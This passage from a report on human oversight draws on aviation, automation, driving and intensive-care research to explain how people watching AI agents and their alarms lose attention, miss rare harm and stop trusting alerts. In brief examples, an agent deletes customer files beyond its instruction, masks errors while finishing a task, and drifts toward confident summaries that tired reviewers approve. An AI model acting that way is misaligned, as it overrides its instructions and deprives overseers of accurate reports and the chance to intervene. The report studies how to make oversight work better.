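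Still, this evidence comes largely from experts recalling incidents that they or the researchers found striking. Nobody counted how often a commander pulled his crew out of a building that did not collapse, so the interviews show how experts can get a warning, but not how reliable those warnings are.

### An explanation or a label?

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that such concepts replace one label with another and cannot be proved wrong. For example, an investigator sees that a pilot flew into danger, concludes that he had lost situation awareness, and then gives that loss as the reason. The air-safety magazine HindSight (2016) describes a US Navy inquiry into a collision that killed a fighter pilot. A vice admiral concluded that the pilot should have had more situational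 awareness and looked outside.

Pilots and controllers seldom use the term "situation awareness". *Coincidence Between the Scientific and Folk Uses of the Term "Situation(al) Awareness"* (2011) examined 81,378 reports from the NASA system and found the term in only 1.4% of them. This shows that "awareness error" is mostly a category that researchers apply later, though people can lack awareness without using the word.

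Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They point to a large body of experiments and argue that awareness can be measured separately from performance. An air traffic controller may know exactly what is happening and still choose badly, or know very little and be lucky. In *En Route Operational Errors and Situation Awareness* (1998), Durso, Truitt and colleagues compared controllers who knew that a separation error was developing with controllers who did not. This comparison makes sense only if a person can be aware of an error and still make it.

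The defence works for experiments like the one in Atlanta, where researchers compare a person's answers with a known state of the airspace, but it doesn't help an investigator whose only evidence is the crash. Both uses of awareness appear in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Charles Billings, a physician and aviation researcher, warns there that using awareness to explain an error is circular. In the same volume, the accident investigator Barry Strauch discusses a crew that flew into a microburst, a violent downward rush of air, near Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994. He argues that flying into it is enough to show that their awareness was deficient, and that this deficiency led them to continue.

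But Strauch's account of who had what information supports a third position. Neville Stanton and colleagues hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, a view that *Broken components versus broken systems* defends in reply to Dekker. At Charlotte, controllers saw lightning over the airport but did not tell the crew. They updated the recorded weather message after the crew had switched to another frequency. Wind sensors all around the airport were giving alerts, but the controller passed on only the one for the north-east. The aircraft's detector was designed to stay silent while the wing flaps were moving, and they were moving when the aircraft met the dangerous wind. The crew of the plane just ahead reported a smooth ride. Thirty-seven people died, although the people and equipment involved together had much of the information needed for a warning.

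The most useful question seems to be where the information was and why it did not reach someone who could act on it. Asking this does not excuse the crew, who had seen heavy rain and a storm cell on their radar. But it leads to changes that telling crews to be more aware would not, such as having controllers pass on lightning sightings.

### How an agent's overseer compares

The engineer in the deletion example has to do the same three things as the controller. She has to perceive a burst of deletions, understand that her instruction did not cover the folder, and project that customer records will soon be permanently lost. Like the Atlanta controllers, she watches events that someone or something else controls. Endsley and Rodgers chose their passive task partly because they thought automation might one day put controllers in that position, and they worried that it would reduce controllers'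 awareness.

The engineer's ten minutes are also longer than the controller's three. But an aircraft can't cover 30 miles in a second, so its recent movement is a good guide to where it will be over the next minute. An agent might spend nine minutes reading files and then delete them all with a single command. Its speed so far would not help her foresee the deletion.

The controller and the engineer also differ in what they can see. Radar shows the controller where an aircraft is, regardless of what its pilot believes. An agent's log may show every command but not which customers still need the files, and the agent itself writes the explanation beside each command. Unlike the controller, who can't stop an aircraft in the air, the engineer can often pause the agent between steps and inspect the files, much as a SAGAT researcher freezes a simulation.

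Overseers also find it harder to form expectations about AI agents. Fires and infections behave much as they did ten years ago, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent within months, and the same model may carry out the same instruction differently from one time to the next. What an overseer learns from one agent may mislead her about its successor. She may do better to learn things that change more slowly, such as how the storage system deletes files and which folders customers use.

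Air traffic controllers see too few serious errors to learn much from them. US centres recorded 430 separation errors in 1993 while handling about 37 million aircraft, or roughly one for every 86,000. Controllers learn from ordinary traffic, where they find out within minutes whether two aircraft passed as they expected. An overseer often gets no such feedback, and may never find out that work she approved contained a silent defect like those in *Looks Fine to Me*.

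Overseers could get some of the missing practice from recorded runs. The replay system used in Atlanta let controllers rewatch their own errors for the first time as they had appeared on the radar screen. A company that keeps its agents' logs could replay runs whose outcomes it knows, pause each one at an unannounced point and ask the overseer what will happen next. The company would need to include plenty of harmless runs and count false alarms as well as correct warnings.

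## What happens to a person's awareness when a machine does the work?

Air traffic controllers learn from ordinary traffic because they handle it themselves. If a machine handled it and left them only the emergencies, they would lose most of their practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over work people used to do by hand.

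She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Operators must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. By then the plant is probably behaving oddly, so they need more skill than they did when they ran it every day, even though they now have less. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting in a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and can't easily tell whether swings in the readings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy corrections.

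An operator's knowledge of a plant fades when a computer runs it. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In plants run by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over from a computer at once has no time to do this.

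Bainbridge thought that monitoring a machine could be impossible for a person. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check each decision as the computer makes it. A human monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. They may look acceptable for too long, because an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault until the fault is beyond control. An AI agent that works around an error to finish its task could similarly hide trouble.

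Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and some of her evidence is anecdotal. For example, she knew of one plant where the operators would switch the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. But psychologists have tested several parts of her argument in the laboratory.

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch for submarines before they began to miss them. Norman Mackworth built a test to find out, which he describes in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they noticed. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, and about a quarter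 or slightly more in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Her claim overstates the decline in this test, since people were still catching nearly three-quarters of the double jumps at the end. But they came every two or three minutes, whereas an overseer may wait weeks for an agent to do something harmful.

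Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured how a target's rarity affects how often people miss it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). People searched cluttered images for a tool, a task similar to screening baggage at an airport. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If an overseer's misses rose in the same way, she would miss three of the ten harmful runs in a set of a thousand. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs would have suggested that she would miss fewer than one of those ten.

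People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner, which is part of the explanation. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) repeated the task but let people correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which someone pressed "nothing there" too fast and realised it a moment later. Wolfe's group later found that in searches more like real baggage screening, people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves, and that they gave fewer false alarms as they missed more targets. So rarity seems mainly to make people less willing to report a target, like a monitor with a raised threshold, and to have less effect on how well they can tell a target from clutter.

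### When the machine is usually right

An overseer usually has other work to do, which makes a machine's failures easier to miss. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 24 people do three tasks on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. Occasionally the system missed a fault, and they had to step in. Those whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system kept switching between high and low reliability caught 82%. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures with either system.

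In this research, complacency means watching an automated system too little because it usually works. The people studied were busy rather than lazy, and it made sense for them to focus on the tasks that needed their attention. An engineer with her own work to finish will likewise watch an agent too little after it has behaved well for a month.

Mica Endsley, who proposed the three levels of situation awareness illustrated by the controller's example, studied what happens after the machine fails. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), she and Esin Kiris gave people navigation problems and a computer adviser. In some conditions people made every decision themselves, in others they shared the decisions with the adviser, and in one the adviser made them all. When the adviser failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to make the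 next one. They had taken in about as much information as the others but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller among people who had shared the decisions.

This suggests that showing an overseer everything the agent does isn't enough. An engineer who planned the storage clean-up herself already knows which folders matter, but one who asked an agent to plan it has to work that out after the alert arrives, during the ten minutes.

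### Tempe, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber required the operator behind the wheel to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

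| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
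| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; can no longer steer round her; starts a one-second delay with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently | Looking at the road |
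| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected the woman early, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Uber's engineers also had not designed it to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators occasionally encountered them and its training covered them.

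The engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. When an emergency called for hard braking, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the hazard was still there afterwards and the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the crash, it only slowed the car gently and sounded the alert. Avoiding the crash then depended on the operator having already seen the danger herself.

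The NTSB calculated that the car could have stopped in time if someone had braked fully by about two seconds before impact. This estimate looks cautious, because at the braking rate police measured at the site, a car going 44 miles an hour stops in about 70 feet, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. By either figure, the alert came too late for braking to stop the car before impact.

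### How long drivers take to take over

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. That was a routine handover, and she might have moved faster in an emergency. But if she had needed three seconds again, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first recognised the emergency, would also have been too late. The alert would have had to sound four or five seconds before impact. At that point the software had detected only a vehicle or an unknown object outside the car's path, and a car that sounded an alert for every such object would do so constantly.

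Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 simulator and test-car studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take back control. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone. When nothing was urgent, the 26 drivers in Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. An average is therefore a poor guide to how much time the slowest drivers need.

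Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers who took back the wheel after only minutes without steering needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Bainbridge's operators might be out of practice by years.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. Nothing blocked the view, and the street lights were bright enough to see her. An attentive operator would not have needed an alert, because she would already have been looking at the road.

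Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's system switched them off when it was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the braking avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the speed to under ten miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the brakes either prevented the car from hitting a dummy or greatly slowed it. A warning at 2.5 seconds would probably have come too late for an operator who took three seconds to respond, so the brakes were the more promising protection.

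### Complacent or breaking the rules?

The NTSB called the car operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account started streaming a television programme before the car reached a public road and continued throughout the trip.

Mackworth's volunteers tried to watch and gradually missed more, whereas the operator had apparently decided before she set off that she did not need to watch all the time. But she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, which could have taught her that looking away was safe. On the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and no crash followed. One crash can't show how much of her behaviour came from the automation and how much she would have done in any dull job.

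Uber had made it easier for her to stop watching. Five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, so no colleague was there to notice. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two people and installed cameras that immediately alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to their supervisor.

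### What overseers of AI agents notice

Companies already rely heavily on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, of which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The same survey found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so many overseers don't have to watch for long stretches as Mackworth's volunteers did, though these figures don't measure how much the overseers notice.

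Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, compared people doing tasks themselves with people overseeing an agent. They built 16 web pages, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users into choices they might not otherwise make. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and could pause the recording or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent did. The participants did not know the study was about manipulation.

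Tang and colleagues write that overseers did better than people working alone on 14 of the 16 patterns. Their own figures show that overseers did better on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. Part of the improvement came from the agent. In an earlier test with nobody overseeing it, Operator had avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five say most about what the overseers themselves added:

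| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced sharing of personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |

Each figure is based on about 11 people, so one person changes it by roughly nine percentage points. The gains on the two consent patterns are still large enough to take seriously, and they are evidence against the idea that overseeing an agent always makes people worse at protecting themselves.

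The overseers were not more aware of the manipulation, though. They reported noticing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They often avoided a trick by ending the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. That is a sensible precaution, but every page contained a trick, so the experiment can't show how often the precaution would have stopped a harmless task.

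Overseeing the agent also had drawbacks. Several people looked only at the product it had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and missed some of the actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One thought it had picked the cheapest product but was not sure. Much like Endsley and Kiris's participants, they could see what was happening without understanding it. They were watching recordings with invented personal details, so nobody had any money at stake.

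*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted errors in three real scientific experiments, in which a researcher worked with a lead agent and several specialised agents under it. The researcher detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors. The agents caught many of the others themselves, often by reading code and logs. The researcher often caught errors through scientific judgement, for example by seeing from a graph that a result made no physical sense. As in Sellen's diaries, errors that nobody noticed are presumably missing from the count.

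The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed silent defects but readily spotted faulty work when the failure was visible. Bainbridge made the same point in 1983, when she wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had stopped checking its work. One said they checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third became careful again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

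People in an experiment know they are being studied, which may make them more careful than they would be at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only starting to examine how people oversee AI systems in their jobs.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

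They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Companies use people's approvals to evaluate agents and sometimes to train them. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make it even easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiment, and their evidence for lasting harm is weaker than their conclusion. They cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system, but writing an essay differs from overseeing an agent. They also rely on developers' accounts of their own boredom and fading attention. Tang and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, too short to show whether anyone's skills decline. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it potential.

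They want developers to design for the overseer's attention as carefully as for the agent's abilities. An agent system could have people record their own judgement before they see the agent's, limit what the agent may do without permission, and group related actions so that people can review them together. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that nobody oversees work they would benefit from approving. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible.

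Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. Airports similarly insert pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of baggage. Wolfe's results suggest that this could help by making targets less rare. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, since operators would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce that risk by telling the overseer immediately which errors were planted. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review and how often they disagree with the agent. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once employers use it as a target.

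The paper answers three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone can evaluate a search result before acting on it, while the overseer of an agent has to follow a long plan as the agent carries it out. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that an explanation helps only someone who is still thinking critically, and that it can persuade that person of something false. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has yet shown this, and that if developers align agents by training them on human ratings, the ratings will come from the same inattentive people.

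Their reply about adaptation is the least convincing, because it shows that overseeing agents is hard but not that people can't get better at it. To find out whether people improve, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months, with a known number of errors in the agents' work, and compare them with colleagues who still did some of the work by hand.

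## Why do people ignore alarms that are sometimes right?

A monitor can alert an overseer to an agent she has stopped watching, but only if she still responds to alarms. How willing she is to respond depends largely on what fraction of the alarms point to real harm. That fraction can be very low even for a monitor that seldom makes mistakes, because harmful actions are so rare.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

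Write *b* for the base rate (how common harmful actions are among all actions), *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. A fraction *bh* of all actions are harmful and set off the alarm, while a fraction (1 − *b*)*f* are harmless and set it off anyway. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives

share of true alarms = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose the engineer's company runs agents that take a million actions a year, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A stricter threshold would lower these rates to 90% and 0.1%.

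| In a million actions | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 99 | 90 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Share of true alarms | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 12 |

In the deletion example, the engineer needed two and a half minutes to understand an alert. At that pace she would spend about 420 hours a year on alarms with the looser threshold and about 45 with the stricter one.

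The stricter threshold gives her about 9,000 fewer alarms but misses nine more harmful actions. The looser one is better only if preventing one harmful action is worth more than about 1,000 interruptions, which may well be true when the harm is losing customer records. But this calculation assumes that she takes the ten-thousandth alarm as seriously as the first.

Developers can easily overlook the problem when they test a monitor. If half of the actions in their test are harmful, 99% of this monitor's alarms will be true, even with the looser threshold. If one action in 100 is harmful, only half of the alarms will be true. If one in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions would have to flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless actions for half of its alarms to be true. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note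 that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low share of true alarms.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have had this problem for decades. Drew, Harris and colleagues (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

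Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. (The paper's term for this share is "false positive rate", but it is not the false alarm rate as defined here.) One patient produced 45% of the checked alarms. That patient's heartbeats looked faint in most of the recorded signals, so the monitor missed some and wrongly reported that the heart had slowed or stopped. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

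About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for one kind of slow heart rhythm. A nurse who learns to distrust alarms in general may therefore distrust even the most reliable ones.

Many true alarms did not require treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can kill, but guidelines do not recommend drug treatment in hospital for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for it, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 marked episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds. Counting false alarms as well, roughly one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 marked an episode long enough to treat. All 12 of these episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

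Staff could have prevented some of the alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, while the hospital's standard alarm limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

People who work among many alarms can become desensitised to them, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. In one case in 2010, a monitor sounded several low heart rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, but none of the staff on the unit remembered hearing them. Investigators from the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

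Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work to measure how much more slowly they respond as alarms increase, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015). The more alarms needing no action a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may also be busier, and that alone could slow her down.

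Little evidence goes beyond response times. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers have not established how closely alarm load and alarm fatigue are related, and do not agree on how to measure the fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If fatigue built up steadily with exposure, the first group should have reported more of it, though a survey this small could miss a modest difference. It seems safe to say that false alarms slow nurses down and have contributed to some deaths, but nobody knows how many.

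### Acting on some alarms and not others

False alarms can make people respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. People may still respond to some alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to all of them or none.

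Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all makes the right choice 75% of the time. A person who acts on a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time, because most of the alarms she acts on are false and she ignores most of the true ones. If the engineer matched her responses this way at the looser threshold, she would act on one alarm in 100 and stop about one of the 99 harmful actions the monitor caught.

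Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found less matching than Bliss and colleagues had. In their first experiment, 56 students did arithmetic while running a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. The alarm had the same 80% hit rate and 40% false alarm rate for everyone. The researchers varied only how common faulty containers were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

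When at least 70% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students acted on nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on nearly all. Ignoring the alarms was sensible when most were false, because students lost two points whether they missed a fault or acted on a false alarm. Students who ignored the alarms also had more time for the arithmetic. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports a similar benefit among student pilots in a simulated flying task, who complied with fewer alerts and flew better as false alerts became more common.

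The same behaviour is dangerous when missing a real problem does far more harm than responding to a false alarm. If one lost set of customer records is as bad as 1,000 interruptions, the engineer should respond even when only one alarm in 100 is true. Yet on an ordinary day, responding to a false alarm takes her a few minutes, and ignoring an alarm almost never has any consequences for her.

### A quick way to check

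The students in that first experiment could act on an alarm or ignore it, but could not check whether it was true. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 other students open a display that always gave the right answer. Checking took about eight seconds and kept them from their arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked nearly all of them, and no student ignored more than 90%. In that group, 98% of decisions about alarms were correct. But the checking reduced their output on the other task, where students with mostly unreliable alarms completed about 61 sums, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

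In a third experiment, checking an alarm took about 14 seconds, nearly twice as long as before, and students still checked most alarms unless 90% of them were true. Adding another task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, students doing three tasks at once ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90% of them.

People therefore seem willing to put up with many false alarms if they can check each one quickly and are not too busy. However, the experiments lasted well under an hour, and the lowest share of true alarms they tested was ten times the share at the looser threshold in the agent example. The results of real checks can also be unclear. In the San Francisco hospital, movement such as brushing teeth could produce a signal that looked like a deadly heart rhythm in every recorded channel but one. The bedside screen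 showed only two of the seven channels, and the unaffected channel was often not one of them. A nurse could print all seven, but that would take time.

A good check for someone overseeing AI agents might be a list of the files an agent is about to delete, with the date a customer last opened each one. If she had to read the agent's whole log instead, she might start ignoring alarms again on a busy day.

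### Trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, distinguishes complying with an alarm, which means acting because it sounds, from relying on it, which means doing nothing because it is silent. Someone can do one without the other. A nurse may ignore an alarm most of the time and still assume that a patient is stable when the monitor is quiet.

In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance (acting when an alarm sounds), while misses mainly reduce reliance (trusting its silence). The four experiments by Manzey and colleagues support this account. In the first, students left containers alone when no alarm sounded if at least 86% of silences were correct, however many false alarms they had experienced. Some other experiments, which Manzey and colleagues cite, found that false alarms also made people less willing to trust silence, so compliance and reliance may not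 be fully separate.

When students could also check containers for which the alarm stayed silent, a few misses were enough to make them do so. They checked almost none of these containers when the alarm's silence was correct 98% of the time, but about 40% when it was correct 93% of the time. With the extra task, that 40% fell to about 9%.

These students knew how often the alarm missed a fault, because they had practised with feedback and the researchers then gave them the exact numbers. An overseer may not know how often her monitor misses a harmful action. In the agent example, only about one in 990,000 actions that raise no alarm is harmful with the looser threshold, and about one in 100,000 with the stricter one. She would be right to trust the monitor's silence in nearly every case, but if nobody discovers the missed actions until months later, she will keep trusting it even if the monitor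 becomes much worse at catching them. A company could check a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm and tell her how many harmful ones it found.

### Can an alarm be worse than none?

An alarm may do little good if people ignore it, and can do harm if it distracts or misleads them. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find how unreliable an automated aid must be before it does harm. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid, scored whether the aid had helped or hurt, and fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

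Wickens and Dixon's 70% is the share of all the system's judgements that are correct, including decisions not to raise an alarm, rather than the share of alarms that are true. When harm is this rare, a useless monitor can easily pass 70%. The monitor with the looser threshold is 99% reliable by this measure, although 99% of its alarms are false. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%, because only one in 10,000 actions is harmful.

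Researchers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration had the same difficulty with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) found that the software looked reliable enough when they counted many easy pairs of aircraft for which it correctly gave no alert, but not when they counted none.

Rein and colleagues also repeated the earlier analysis with a stricter method and 12 studies, and put the crossover at 65%, with a much wider confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that automation made people do worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, the data had no crossover. The researchers also found no reliable relationship between the share of true alarms and how much an aid helped.

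The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence for a general limit, and no evidence about how many of a monitor's alarms must be true. The studies do show that people often benefit from imperfect aids, though in all of the studies people could also see the raw information.

### Controllers who act before the alarm

Air traffic control seems a likely place for the cry-wolf effect. Software alerts controllers when it predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 such alerts at US centres and found that 45% were false overall, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%.

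Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that the unanswered alerts included true ones or that these controllers responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper by the same group, found that aircraft did not lose the required separation more often where more alerts were false.

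The controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They were already looking for conflicts, like the Atlanta controllers who remembered few details but picked out most of the conflicting pairs. They used the alert as a second opinion on a situation they could see on their screens, much as the students with a quick check did. Someone who already knows that one of the two aircraft is about to turn can easily dismiss a false alert.

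Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, had found the same habit in voice recordings and computer data from 22 US facilities. At centres that handle traffic between airports, controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts, and none of the unanswered alerts was followed by an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, 67% of the time they had done so before the alert. Many alerts were so brief that the controller must have already solved the problem, or it must have resolved itself.

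The researchers estimated that between 81% and 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. This is far above the 45% that Wickens and colleagues counted as false, mainly because it includes alerts that were correct by the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information. A controller may find such an alert as annoying as a false one, and ignoring it is less risky because she has already dealt with the aircraft.

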